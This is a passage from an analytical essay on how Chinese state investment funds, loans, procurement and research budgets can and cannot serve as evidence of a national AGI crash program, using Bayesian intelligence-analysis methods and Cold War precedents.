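# State investment funds and budget flows as evidence of a rival's AGI priority

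## The question and the channels through which Chinese state money reaches AI

Governments and researchers often study a rival state's investment funds, budgets, bank loans and government contracts to judge whether it is trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Nearly all published work of this kind concerns China, where state money reaches technology companies by many separate routes and the public accounts are incomplete.

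The National AI Industry Investment Fund, or National AI Fund, shows the difficulty of treating a state fund as evidence of priority. China's industry and finance ministries set it up in January 2025 with 60.06 billion yuan, about 8.2 billion dollars, and many people took the launch as a sign of national resolve. Ma and Tan (2025), in *China sets up 60b yuan national AI fund to accelerate tech innovation*, reported experts' view that it showed a push for global leadership in AI. Maginative's *Inside China's State-Backed $8.2 Billion AI Investment Strategy* said it showed "Beijing's determination". Twenty-one months later, 战投观察, a Chinese account that follows state investors, published a tally, *中网投、中移动链长基金、国智投的 AI 项目投资统计* (2026), that found only about 5.4 billion yuan of disclosed investment, under a tenth of the fund.

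That count, dated 22 October 2026, is probably too low, because officials have never published a list of the fund's holdings and some of its purchases have no public price. A week later, 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026) relayed a report that the fund had put another 1 billion yuan into the AI company DeepSeek, which would raise the total to just over a tenth of the launch figure. Still, on the public evidence, treating the launch figure as money spent would overstate the fund's spending about tenfold.

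### Why anyone looks at the money

AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A crash program is a state effort that concentrates money, people and equipment on one goal under central direction and a deadline. The standard example is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Industrial policy is state support for building up whole industries, spread over many firms and places. A government could spend the same sum on either, so a large total is not enough to distinguish them.

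The difference matters to other governments. If Washington believed that Beijing had committed the state's resources to reaching AGI first, it would see a much stronger case for hurrying and for cutting safety tests short. If that belief were false, the United States would be taking those risks to beat a crash program that did not exist, and its hurry might persuade Beijing to start one. The Manhattan Project is a partial precedent, since fear of a German bomb helped to launch it and the German effort never came near the same scale. Missing a real crash program would also be dangerous, because other states would lose time they needed to negotiate or prepare. Analysts disagree about which mistake is more likely in China's case.

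Spending is an attractive clue to a state's priorities because it commits resources in a way that speeches do not. It also leaves traces where outsiders can search, which is how news of the National AI Fund came out. Global Times' *China sets up 60 billion yuan investment fund to accelerate AI innovations* (2025) relayed a newspaper report based on Qichacha, an online company-records service. Officials laid out the fund's purpose that April.

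Words are a poorer guide, partly because the Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, can mean either human-level AI or "general-purpose AI", a system that handles many kinds of task. The English abbreviation is also used loosely. 战投观察 notes that the speech-technology company Unisound was labelled the Hong Kong exchange's first "AGI" stock when it listed in June 2025. Even speakers who clearly mean human-level AI may not speak for the state. *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, repeatedly told investors in May 2026 that the goal was AGI, which is good evidence about Liang but weak evidence about the Chinese state.

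### Following one yuan

Chinese state money reaches AI through several channels, not a single office. *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026) describes layers of national funds, local investment vehicles, state-owned companies and privately managed funds. Budgets, bank loans and purchases provide further support. Interpreting a sum of money as evidence requires knowing who decided where it went, who owns what it bought, and whether the recipient must repay it.

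The central budget is the most direct route. The Ministry of Finance allots money to ministries and research agencies, which award grants to universities, laboratories and companies. Officials and expert reviewers choose the projects. Recipients that spend a grant as agreed do not have to repay it. Under China's Science and Technology Progress Law, they also normally keep the resulting patents and software, though the state reserves the right to use them for national security or a major public interest.

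State money invested through a national fund passes through several institutions before it buys shares in a company. This pattern comes from the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund, which the state raised in three phases (2014, 2019 and 2024) to build up the chip industry. The Ministry of Finance holds the largest stake in the 344-billion-yuan third phase, alongside state banks and investment firms with ties to local governments (Fortune, 2024). The third phase then supplied 60 billion of the National AI Fund's 60.06 billion yuan (zhangxinyue, 2025). It is the AI fund's sole limited partner, which means it provides money but leaves a manager to run the fund and choose its investments. The manager is Guozhi Investment, a state-backed firm in Shanghai (The Star, 2025).

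At the end of that chain, the fund owns shares, while the company still owns its models and machines. The company has no debt to repay, but the fund has a life of 13 years and must eventually sell its shares to return money to its investors. The fund's influence over the company depends on the contract. 郑 (2026) reported in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* that in DeepSeek's first funding round, every outside investor except the National AI Fund had to invest through a partnership that Liang manages, and gave up its votes.

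A guidance fund is a government-sponsored investment fund that buys stakes in firms or other funds and tries to attract outside money. Provinces, cities and urban districts run such funds. Wang, in *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, explains that the managers of national guidance funds rarely invest directly and instead pass money to regional funds or private venture capital firms. The national venture capital guidance fund has three tiers. The national company invests in regional funds, which invest in smaller funds. Private firms typically run the smaller funds and choose the companies. China Daily's *Venture capital guidance funds projected to empower tech innovation firms* (2025) lists the three regional funds, which cover Beijing and its neighbours, the Yangtze delta, and the area around Guangdong, Hong Kong and Macao.

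According to Wang, some government investors limit the private manager's freedom by insisting on approving every decision, or by vetoing companies and selecting others themselves. Local officials often add a reinvestment requirement, under which the company must bring some of the money back to the local economy in some form. The fund owns a stake, as a national fund would, and the company repays nothing unless the contract contains a buyback clause, discussed below.

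Cities also borrow through local government financing vehicles (LGFVs), which are companies that a local government owns and that borrow and invest on its behalf. A city that wants a data centre can have its LGFV take out loans or sell bonds, build and equip the centre, and rent out the computing power. City leaders make the decision, but the LGFV owns the data centre and owes the debt. This is off-budget spending, meaning public spending that does not appear in the government's published budget, because it is recorded in the company's books. A special bond is more visible. A provincial government issues it, within a quota that Beijing sets, for projects that should repay it from their own income. In both cases, lenders expect repayment with interest. An AI company that rents the servers at a low price may never be recorded as receiving state support.

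State banks also lend directly to AI companies. Policy banks, such as China Development Bank, lend to serve government goals. The big commercial banks, most of them under state control, lend for profit but under official guidance. In March 2025, for instance, the State Council, China's cabinet, issued instructions on finance that China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* interprets as making technology a top priority. The central bank can encourage such loans through relending, in which it lends cheaply to commercial banks against the loans they make to favoured borrowers. The commercial bank chooses the borrower, which owns whatever it buys with the loan and owes the principal and interest.

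Banks can also provide money by buying equity, which a study of loans alone will miss. 姚 (2026), in *一周产业基金｜银行系AIC加码早期投资；沈阳发布10亿元AI基金*, describes a Shenzhen fund in which the investment arm of the Bank of Communications joined a city-owned investor and a district government to buy shares in young technology firms, including AI and robotics companies.

In procurement, the state is a customer. A ministry, a police bureau or the army specifies what it wants and chooses a supplier, often by tender. The buyer gets the equipment or the use of the service, and the supplier usually keeps the underlying model. The money is payment for what the supplier delivers, so the supplier doesn't repay it.

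Capital expenditure (capex), a company's spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips, is usually not state money. Alibaba, for example, decides how many servers to buy, owns them, and pays for them with money from its profits, shareholders and lenders. The exceptions are spending by state-owned companies and purchases partly paid for by subsidies. Published totals can mix private and state spending. For example, China Banking News cites an estimate that combines the AI spending of Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance with that of the three large telecom operators, which are state-owned.

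A state-owned company can also fill several of these roles at once. China Mobile, one of the three operators, has a 26 billion yuan investment fund. According to 战投观察, that fund bought a stake in a quantum-computing firm that already supplied China Mobile's cloud business, and the two now do research together. An analyst would find this one relationship under procurement, equity investment and perhaps research spending.

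### Four sizes of one fund

Much confusion about Chinese funds arises because what a fund is "worth" can mean four different amounts. Suppose a city announces an AI fund of 10 billion yuan. This is its target capital, the amount it hopes to raise. A year later, investors have signed contracts for 6 billion, the committed capital. Managers normally call in money only as they need it, so investors have so far handed over 2 billion, the paid-in capital. The fund has put 0.8 billion of that into companies, which is its invested capital. A newspaper may report the fund as 10 billion yuan while a researcher finds 0.8 billion in company filings, and both figures are correct.

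Real funds show equally wide gaps. The China Internet Investment Fund, a national fund dating from January 2017, had a planned size of 100 billion yuan and paid-in capital of 30.1 billion, according to October 2026 figures from 战投观察. The Shenzhen fund with the bank among its founders has a target of 2 billion yuan and a first instalment of 0.6 billion. Published figures can also differ without explanation. China Daily gives each of the three regional funds a total value of over 50 billion yuan, whereas Wang puts their registered capital at roughly 30 to 47 billion each. Registered capital is the sum a fund enters in the company register, and researchers commonly use it to measure commitments. The larger number is most likely a target.

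The National AI Fund's 60.06 billion yuan is likewise a registered sum, and the 5.4 billion is the visible part of its invested capital. Comparing the two is fair only if we account for the fund's age. After 21 months it was a little over an eighth of the way through its 13-year term, so the low share of invested money is less strange than it first looks, though it fits poorly with the idea of a deadline.

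### Why a yuan of equity is not a yuan of subsidy

Even two sums that have both reached companies may not be comparable, because the subsidy is only the part of a payment that the recipient could not have got on market terms. That part differs greatly between a grant, a loan and a purchase of shares.

A grant of 100 million yuan is a subsidy of the full amount. If a state bank instead lends 100 million yuan for five years at 2 percent, with the principal due at the end, and an ordinary lender would have charged 6 percent, the borrower saves 4 million yuan a year. Discounted at the market rate, the five annual savings are worth 4 × (1 − 1.06⁻⁵) / 0.06, or about 17 million yuan, which is the subsidy in the loan. If the borrower fails to repay and the bank does not pursue repayment, the subsidy can approach the full 100 million.

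When the state buys shares, the subsidy is the amount it pays above what private investors would have paid. If it pays 100 million yuan for a tenth of a company and private investors would have paid only 70 million, the subsidy is 30 million. We can observe what private investors would have paid only when some of them buy at the same time, as they did in DeepSeek's first round. The National AI Fund paid about 0.98 billion yuan for 0.28 percent, which matches the valuation of 350 billion yuan that 财新网's *工信部：600亿元国家AI基金投出一批项目 人工智能企业超6600家* (2026) gives for the whole company after the round. The fund seems to have paid the going price and kept voting rights that the other investors gave up, so the purchase seems to have included little subsidy.

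Buyback clauses push equity further towards debt. They oblige a company to repurchase the investor's stake, with interest, if it misses a target such as a stock-market listing date. Wang reports that more than 80 percent of Chinese venture and private-equity deals contain such a clause, and that in roughly two thirds of cases the founder is personally liable. A state fund with this right holds something close to a loan, plus a share of the profits if the company does well. Some provinces are meanwhile moving money from grants into equity. 姚 mentions a seed fund of 1 billion yuan in Fujian, the province's second under a pilot scheme that turns grants into investments. A company there could receive as much cash as before, but much less of it would be subsidy.

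Comparisons between countries often ignore these distinctions. Global Trade Alert's *China* entry on the National AI Fund lists the launch under subsidies, which is reasonable for a trade database but does not mean that all 60 billion yuan is subsidy. Wang warns against comparing the 47.5 billion dollars in the Big Fund's third phase with the 52.7 billion that the United States set aside for semiconductors in its CHIPS and Science Act. The American package consists of grants and tax credits, while the Big Fund buys shares and works alongside other subsidies and tax breaks that its headline figure leaves out. That figure is therefore larger than the subsidy inside the fund but smaller than the state's total support for chipmakers.

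## How spending can count as evidence of intent

Intelligence agencies have long tried to infer a rival's aims from its economy. Noren recounts in *CIA's Analysis of the Soviet Economy* that in 1951 Max Millikan, the first head of the CIA's economic research office, wrote that potential enemies' economic actions were "likely to reveal intentions". This is partly because economic actions can use up resources. Yarhi-Milo (2013) explains in *In the Eye of the Beholder* that an action that costs nothing is poor evidence of a government's plans, because governments with quite different plans could all take it. An action is better evidence if it uses up large resources that the government cannot recover, or if it severely limits what the government can do later. By that standard, a grant is stronger evidence than a purchase of shares at the market price, since the state can sell the shares, and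 announcing a fund's target size is weaker evidence than either.

A government's spending shows how much it wants something, but often leaves its goal unclear. In a chapter called *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, the CIA analyst Richards Heuer compared this kind of evidence to a fever. A high temperature is good evidence that a patient is ill, but it does little to identify the illness because so many illnesses cause one. Likewise, large AI spending is better evidence that Beijing cares about AI than that it is racing to build AGI.

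### Four explanations for the same money

In a chapter of *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), a collection of articles first written for use inside the CIA, Heuer argues that most analysts start with the answer they suspect is right and look for support, without noticing that most of the support fits other answers equally well. He recommends listing every reasonable explanation first, then checking each piece of evidence against all of them. Large Chinese spending on AI has at least four reasonable explanations.

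State spending on AI could be part of an AGI crash program. The Jamestown Foundation (2025), a Washington research institute, comes close to this view when it describes China's AI effort as a "state-directed project of geoeconomic power". But its description covers the everyday use of AI across the economy as well as frontier research, so much of what it describes would also count as industrial policy.

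The second explanation is broad industrial policy, in which the state wants AI in factories, hospitals and government offices and supports many companies in the hope that some will succeed.

China may also be spending to make its own chips because the United States restricts sales of advanced chips to it. Chinese phone makers, carmakers and armed forces would need those chips even if no official believed in AGI. In early 2025, the newsletter ChinaTalk staged a debate between a "Believer" and a "Skeptic" on whether China was racing to AGI. The Skeptic made this argument about the third phase of the Big Fund, China's national chip fund.

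Finally, the state may have joined a commercial boom. Private investors and large technology companies expect AI to be profitable, and state funds and banks invest alongside them, partly to share the gains.

| | Recipients | Timing | Purpose | Tolerance of loss | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AGI crash program** | One lab or a few, plus their suppliers | A sudden jump, then fast spending towards a deadline | Computing power and staff for frontier models | Very high; no need for repayment | High for technical work and probably for budgets |
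| **Industrial policy** | Many firms in many places | Steady, in step with multi-year plans | Applications, factories, local jobs and tax income | Moderate; some firms may fail, but officials must protect state capital | Low at launch, patchy afterwards |
| **Chip self-sufficiency** | Chipmakers and their suppliers of tools and materials | Jumps after new export controls | Replacements for foreign chips of all kinds | High for years, if supply becomes safer | High for suppliers that sanctions could hit |
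| **Commercial boom** | Firms that private investors already favour | Alongside private money, and falling when valuations fall | Sales, stock-market listings and investment returns | Low; the state invests on market terms | Ordinary business confidentiality |

Several of these explanations can be true at once. A government could run a crash program and an industrial policy in the same year, and a crash program would need chips. It is therefore easier to ask whether a crash program exists, and to use the other three to explain what an outsider would see if one didn't.

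The crash-program row also rests on the assumption that AGI requires very large amounts of computing power in few hands, which not everyone accepts. *Wuhan's AI Development*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes another approach, which supplements the usual large models with AI agents that learn by interacting with natural environments. The city of Wuhan is testing this approach ahead of a planned national rollout. An AGI effort of that kind could spread its money across many sites and look much like industrial policy in the accounts.

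### The likelihood ratio

An observation helps to choose between two explanations only if it is more probable under one than under the other. The likelihood ratio measures this difference by dividing the probability of the observation if there is a crash program by its probability if there is none. A ratio of 1 means the observation doesn't help. *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, by Zlotnick, who took part in CIA research on the method, gives the example of foreign troops moving to a border. If an analyst thinks this is twice as likely when war is imminent as when it is not, the ratio is 2.

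Bayes' theorem then gives the rule for changing one's mind:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose an analyst initially puts the chance of a Chinese crash program at 10 percent, or odds of 1 to 9. The probabilities in the following table are assumed, to illustrate the method, and each row starts again from 10 percent.

| Observation | Probability if there is a program | Probability if there is none | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a program afterwards |
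|---|---|---|---|---|
| The state launches a national AI fund | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.125 | about 11% |
| Half of such a fund goes to one lab's computing power | 0.4 | 0.02 | 20 | about 69% |
| Researchers find no named budget line for AGI | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.74 | about 8% |

The launch of the new fund raises the probability of a crash program only from 10 percent to about 11 percent (prior odds of 1/9 times a likelihood ratio of 1.125 are 0.125, and 0.125 / 1.125 is about 0.11). The launch is weak evidence because a state with no crash program would probably launch such a fund too. The same fund can be strong evidence later, depending on who receives the money.

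The figure of 0.8 is an average over the three other explanations. Suppose the remaining 90 percent is split into 50 points for industrial policy, 20 for chip self-sufficiency and 20 for a commercial boom, and that the chances of seeing a new AI fund under these explanations are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.65. The weighted average is (50 × 0.9 + 20 × 0.7 + 20 × 0.65) / 90, or 0.8. This average changes as an analyst learns more. Zlotnick describes a large country that has threatened a small neighbour for months and then moves troops to the border. By then the only believable alternative to invasion is extreme pressure, which would also involve moving troops, so the movement is about equally likely under either explanation and has a ratio of about 1. An analyst who knows how many industrial funds China has set up should likewise not be surprised by another.

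The jump to 69 percent depends heavily on the 0.02. In a boom, a state fund might follow private investors into the leading lab. If the chance of that were 0.1, the ratio would fall to 4 and the result to about 31 percent. The result also depends on the starting estimate. With a ratio of 20, someone who began at 2 percent would end at 29 percent, and someone who began at 30 percent would end at 90 percent. Two careful people can therefore accept the same evidence and still disagree, though their estimates should move in the same direction.

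News of the investment might also be wrong. Suppose the press always reports such an investment when it happens, and has a 5 percent chance of reporting one that never happened. The chance of seeing the report is then 43 percent with a crash program and 6.9 percent without one. The ratio of these chances is about 6, down from 20, which lowers the probability of a crash program from 69 percent to about 41 percent. Zlotnick adds that analysts tend to judge a report's accuracy by whether it fits what they already believe, which makes this correction hard to apply fairly.

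The missing budget line lowers the estimate only a little because a crash program could well hide its money. Heuer warns against dismissing deception just because no sign of it has turned up, since good deception leaves few signs. He also wants analysts to ask what they should be seeing if an explanation were true, and why they are not seeing it. Analysts who do this cannot simply assume, as is common in this field, that China is hiding its best work. Michael Kuiken, a member of a commission that advises the US Congress on China, said of Chinese AI in May 2025 that "their best is behind the curtain" and that Americans should always assume so, The Washington Times (2025) reported. That assumption may be sensible caution for a military planner, but it fails as a way to estimate what China is doing because finding no evidence could never lower the estimate.

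A search that finds nothing is stronger evidence against a program if the program would be hard to hide. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that researchers can trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the company that owns them, and could probably trace all but about a million. It judges that a site with the power of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips would be difficult, though not impossible, to conceal. A missing budget line is weak evidence against a program, but a careful search that found no large data centres would be stronger evidence. Governments also have tools that outside researchers lack. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that they could use financial intelligence to detect covert projects renting chips or hiring staff.

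Zlotnick also points out that evidence of a government's policy in January is weaker evidence of its policy in February, because governments reconsider. A fund launched in early 2025 is mainly evidence of what Chinese leaders wanted in 2024. Some events also change a rival's policy without being evidence of it. Zlotnick's example is President Kennedy's public warnings in 1962 against Soviet missiles in Cuba. Kennedy meant to prevent their deployment, but someone applying the formula without thinking might have counted his warnings as evidence that the missiles were coming. In 2024 Kuiken's commission recommended that the United States start its own Manhattan Project-like program for AGI. That recommendation might make a Chinese program more likely, but it is not evidence that one already existed. Zlotnick advises estimating the effect of such events on the odds directly.

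### Concentration by sector and by recipient

Since the recipients are so informative, it helps to measure how concentrated the money is. The simplest measure is the top-recipient share, the percentage that goes to the largest recipient. The Herfindahl index takes all recipients into account. It is the sum of their squared shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

If one lab receives 80 percent of a fund and four others receive 5 percent each, H is 0.8² + 4 × 0.05², or 0.65. If twenty companies receive equal amounts, H is 20 × 0.05², or 0.05. Dividing 1 by H gives the number of equal recipients that would produce the same H, which is about one and a half for the first fund and twenty for the second.

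Two funds can have the same top share but different Herfindahl indexes. A fund that gives 40 percent of its money to one company and 1 percent to each of sixty others has an index of about 0.17, while a fund that divides its money 40, 30 and 30 among three companies has an index of about 0.34.

Neither measure captures concentration by sector, which is what most headlines describe. A fund that buys only chip companies puts all its money into one sector, but if it has twenty equal holdings, its recipient index is still 0.05. In industrial policy, the state normally picks an industry and then spreads money across it, because the industry needs designers, toolmakers and suppliers of materials, any one firm might fail, and each province wants a firm of its own. By contrast, a crash program to train one very large model would need to put much of the money and many of the chips under one organisation's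 control. ChinaTalk said it would change its view if it saw radical centralisation of resources together with a change of tone in public statements.

The index is easy to misuse. A young fund with a single purchase has an index of 1 even if 95 percent of its money is still in the bank, so the index means little without the amount invested. Subsidiaries of one group should count as one recipient. A fund that invests in twenty smaller funds has twenty recipients on paper, but all twenty might buy shares in the same lab. A high index also does not rule out a commercial boom, since private investors crowd into a few leading labs too. If the state pays the same price as private investors, as the National AI Fund seems to have done when it bought into DeepSeek, the purchase fits a boom at least as well as a crash program.

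A single payment can also stand out. In *China's Advanced AI Research*, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022) describe a grant they found while building a system for CSET to monitor Chinese progress towards "general AI", meaning broadly capable AI that need not match a human mind. China's main funder of basic science had awarded about $10.2 million for a brain-mapping system at a university in Wuhan, nearly ninety times the average grant in their sample of projects linking AI and the brain. They set it aside as an outlier. After Wuhan opened an AI computing centre and became home to a general-AI project in 2021, they concluded that they had missed a clue. The grant's size did justify a second look, but such systems are expensive whatever their purpose, and the grant was easier to read as a clue once the later events were known.

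Their list of warning signs includes higher budgets, investment decisions, suspicious government purchases and concentrations of computing power. The list is meant to tell analysts where to look and doesn't estimate how often each sign would appear without an AGI effort. Higher budgets would appear under all four explanations, so concentrated computing power should better distinguish between them.

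### One decision, many announcements

Multiplying likelihood ratios works only if each new observation adds information to the earlier ones. In China, one decision by the central leadership commonly leads to a ministry plan, provincial plans, a bank's lending target and articles in the state press. ChinaTalk notes that party media usually follow a big policy announcement with clarifications. An analyst who counts each document as separate evidence will become far too confident.

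In another example with assumed numbers, a national AI plan is twice as likely if there is a crash program as if there is not, and five provincial plans repeat it. Treating all six plans as independent evidence gives a combined likelihood ratio of 2⁶, or 64, which raises a 10 percent estimate of a crash program to 88 percent. But provincial officials will almost certainly copy the national plan whether or not a crash program exists, so each copy has a ratio of about 1. The combined ratio is therefore still about 2, and the correct estimate is about 18 percent.

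Analysts should count the original decision once, then judge each later document by how probable it was given everything already known. A provincial plan might still add evidence if it departed from the national one, for example by ordering all local data centres to reserve their chips for a single lab. The same rule applies to money. The Big Fund's third phase financed the National AI Fund, so the two launches are not separate sums or wholly separate signs of resolve.

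Two observations can count as separate evidence even if they share a cause, provided that the cause is the crash program itself. For example, a secret lab might both hire physicists and order transformers. If hiring and ordering are unrelated when no such lab exists, analysts can multiply their likelihood ratios. Zlotnick calls this conditional independence and admits that analysts new to probability find it obscure.

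### What the CIA learned from Soviet budgets

Cold War analysts of the Soviet Union faced the same problem with more funding, and Noren's history shows where spending data helped them. After Stalin's death in 1953, American officials wondered whether the new leadership intended to favour consumers. CIA economists concluded that it did and that growth in defence spending would fall sharply. Their later estimates showed that defence spending did fall. They also used costs to test others' forecasts. When one intelligence estimate predicted very large numbers of Soviet fighter aircraft and missiles, they objected that building so many would slow the growth of heavy industry and require a far larger electronics industry than anyone expected. Budgets may be most useful for ruling programs out, since a country is probably not pursuing a program it could not pay for or equip.

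Total spending was harder to estimate. In 1976 the CIA raised its estimate of Soviet defence spending in 1970 from 29 billion rubles to between 40 and 50 billion. About 90 percent of the increase came from a better understanding of Soviet prices and costs, and very little from discovering more weapons. The new figure therefore barely changed the CIA's view of Soviet military strength, but it mattered for judging priorities because the country was giving up more to maintain its forces than the agency had thought.

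What the money bought was often more revealing than how much was spent. The CIA's *Intelligence Assessment Prepared in the Central Intelligence Agency* found that the Soviet armed forces directly used less than 5 percent of the country's refined petroleum, while defence took a large share of its best scientists, engineers and managers. Similarly, an AGI program might be a small item in China's national accounts but employ a large share of top researchers.

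Spending can also get too much attention because agencies are good at counting it. Yarhi-Milo studied more than 30,000 documents on how American and British officials judged Soviet and Nazi intentions, and found that intelligence agencies relied on the military inventories they had spent years learning to measure, while political leaders trusted vivid impressions from personal meetings more. An essay in War on the Rocks, an online magazine about security, argues that analysts should now take leaders' public statements more seriously, though it accepts that leaders often mislead about timing and means.

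Even a correct spending figure can leave intent unclear. Through the late 1970s the CIA said that Soviet defence spending was rising by 4 to 5 percent a year. In 1983 it announced that weapons purchases had been flat since 1976. Its analysts suggested that the causes were production delays, shortages of energy and materials, and perhaps a decision to spend less. In a later draft that the CIA never published, analysts argued that Soviet planners had most probably built the slowdown into their five-year plan, which would have made it a matter of policy.

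## Published budgets and research grants

China publishes much more about its spending than the Soviet Union did, but an outsider cannot look up the figure for AI. MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China, reports in *China's 2026 budget prioritizes technology, reveals stretched public finances* (2026) that the main budget sorts spending into more than 20 categories, such as defence, education, industry, and science and technology. AI money can fall under several of these, so finding a total means estimating AI's share of each. Two American teams tried to do this for 2018, and one arrived at billions of dollars while the other arrived at $138 million. Both figures are too old to describe China now, but the gap between them shows how much any such estimate depends on the researchers' choices.

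### CSET's estimate for 2018

The larger estimate began as a check on a claim by VeraLinn Jamieson, an American Air Force general. In July 2018, Jamieson estimated China's AI spending at $12 billion in 2017 and predicted at least $70 billion by 2020. Jamieson did not specify that the money came from the government or was for research, but commentators compared the $70 billion with the roughly $4 billion that the Pentagon planned to spend on AI research.

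*Chinese Public AI R&D Spending* (Acharya and Arnold, 2019), a paper for CSET, starts from the Ministry of Finance's accounts for 2018, which combine central and local government. The accounts show 832.7 billion yuan of spending on science and technology. Of this, 436.7 billion yuan ($63.3 billion) falls under three headings that match the usual parts of research and development (R&D): basic research, applied research and experimental development. The rest covers items such as administration and public education about science, plus a large sum that the ministry does not itemise.

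Acharya and Arnold then estimated how much of the R&D was for AI. For basic research, they looked at the National Natural Science Foundation of China, the country's largest funder of such work, because its grants are public. A keyword search of titles and abstracts in a grants database found 1,268 AI grants worth $118 million, or 3.1 percent of the foundation's grants for 2018. In the foundation's own figures for its main grant program, AI's share was 1.2 percent, or 3.2 percent with "automation" included. They applied a range of 1 to 3 percent to all 64.9 billion yuan of basic research funding.

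That step assumes that China's other funders of basic research support AI to about the same degree. As a check, they searched Chinese academic articles from 2018 and found AI terms in 3.2 percent of them. The agreement is reassuring, but both searches used the same keywords, so they share the same faults. The list includes "random forest" and "support vector machine", which researchers in many fields use as ordinary statistical tools, and several of the largest grants it matched had little to do with AI.

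The evidence was thinner for applied research and experimental development, which are much larger. Acharya and Arnold reviewed 40 calls for proposals from the National Key R&D Programs, in which the government invites teams to solve specified practical problems. The calls covered 594 sub-projects and 13.6 billion yuan. They counted 22 sub-projects as AI under a strict rule, which required the description to mention AI, intelligent systems or an AI method. A generous rule that also accepted words like "smart", "robot" and "autonomous" raised the count to 85.

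The calls gave no budgets for individual sub-projects, so Acharya and Arnold assumed that all the sub-projects in a program received equal amounts. On that assumption, AI's share of the money was 3 percent under the strict rule and 13 percent under the generous one. They lowered the higher estimate to 10 percent because many of the extra sub-projects counted under the generous rule were robotics or "smart" infrastructure projects that would probably spend much of their money on hardware.

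| | Ministry's total for 2018 (yuan) | Assumed AI share | Estimated AI spending (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research | 64.9 billion | 1–3% | 0.65–2 billion |
| Applied research and experimental development | 371.8 billion | 3–10% | 11–37 billion |
| All civilian R&D | 436.7 billion | | about 11.7–39 billion ($1.7–5.7 billion) |

Well over 90 percent of the result comes from the applied row, where 13.6 billion yuan of calls represent 371.8 billion yuan of spending, a ratio of 1 to 27. The calls date from October 2018 to August 2019, so most of them came after the year they are supposed to describe. Acharya and Arnold rate their certainty about this row as low and ask readers not to cite the component figures on their own. They also add a very uncertain 1.8 to 19 billion yuan for military AI research, which brings the total to between $2.0 billion and $8.4 billion.

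The paper is more convincing as evidence of an upper limit on government AI spending. Even $20 billion for AI would have been nearly a third of the R&D spending that the ministry reported across all levels of government, and $70 billion would have exceeded the total. This argument depends only on the ministry's total being roughly right, not on the keyword searches. In 2017, the statistics bureau's separate count was within about 13 percent of that total.

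### A narrower count

The $138 million comes from *A Brief Examination of Chinese Government Expenditures on Artificial Intelligence R&D* (Colvin, Liu and colleagues, 2020), written at the Science and Technology Policy Institute. The institute is part of the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), which does research for the US government. The paper examines which Chinese spending can fairly be compared with US federal spending on civilian AI research. Part of the team had already proposed tests for this in *A Tentative Framework for Examining U.S. and Chinese Expenditures* (Colvin, Babou and colleagues, 2019). The money had to come from the central government, support AI, support R&D, and be an actual outlay or a real budget item, not an aspiration.

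The definition of AI came from the US government's accounts for computing research, which divide projects into eleven categories by main purpose. The AI category covers work mainly about AI itself, such as learning algorithms, computer vision, language processing and chips designed for neural networks. A robot that uses machine vision counts as robotics, and a smart-city project counts as networked physical systems.

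Colvin and colleagues collected the Natural Science Foundation's awards from its website and counted five subject codes as AI. Awards under those codes totaled 210 million yuan, about 1 percent of the grants they examined. They also gathered 62 National Key R&D Programs worth 22 billion yuan. A keyword search found 61 possible AI projects, but after reading the descriptions they kept only 11, worth 162 million yuan, or 0.7 percent of the money. They counted another 540 million yuan from the budget of a national AI "megaproject", discussed below, by assuming that its research tasks received equal amounts.

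The resulting $138 million is a lower bound for three funding programs. The $654 million in the AI category of the US budget request for 2020 covers civilian agencies across the federal government, so comparing the two figures does not show that China was spending a fifth as much. Even grants from similar agencies cover different expenses. The US National Science Foundation can pay up to two months of a senior researcher's salary, while its Chinese counterpart pays none.

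Colvin and colleagues declined to estimate a national total. The Natural Science Foundation and the Key R&D Programs together made up only about 10 percent of China's roughly $60 billion in civilian government R&D, and were among its most transparent parts. The team doubted that anyone could study the other 90 percent as closely. It also noted that both groups had picked programs already known to fund AI, so the AI shares they found might be higher than those in the rest of the budget.

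### Definition and extrapolation

Applying each team's AI shares to the same national total separates the two causes of the gap. The table leaves out the megaproject. The $0.5 billion is what Colvin and colleagues' definition would imply under CSET's method, but they did not make this calculation and would probably reject it.

| Definition of AI | AI money found in the documents examined | Same method applied to all civilian government R&D |
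|---|---|---|
| Colvin and colleagues | $56 million | about $0.5 billion |
| Acharya and Arnold, strict | $80 million | $1.7 billion |
| Acharya and Arnold, generous | $321 million | $5.7 billion |

Extrapolation multiplies Colvin and colleagues' figure by about 9. It multiplies Acharya and Arnold's figures by about 20, because they examined fewer documents. The choice of definition accounts for a further factor, ranging from 3.5 for the strict version to 12 for the generous one.

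Some of that last difference arose because the two teams read different calls. But Colvin and colleagues' sample suggests that this was a small part of it, at least at the low end. They placed 44 of their 61 keyword matches in AI or a neighbouring field such as robotics or data analysis, and those 44 projects received about 3.5 percent of the money, close to the 3 percent that Acharya and Arnold found with their strict rule. The teams had found much the same kind of project but disagreed about whether to call it AI.

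Both definitions are imperfect for finding an AGI program. The broad one includes factory robots and traffic systems. The narrow one would classify a giant computing centre for training AI models as computing infrastructure rather than AI, and it excludes most of the foundation's grants for AI inspired by neuroscience, which some Chinese researchers regard as a route to general AI.

Extrapolation is a bigger problem for this purpose because it assumes that AI's share is similar across the whole research budget. If the state had given one laboratory a very large sum in 2018, the money would probably have arrived as direct institutional funding, which Colvin and colleagues say they left out, so both teams could have missed it. Their work is therefore decent evidence about how widely China supported AI research through open competitions, but poor evidence about whether it was concentrating money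 elsewhere.

### The science budget since 2018

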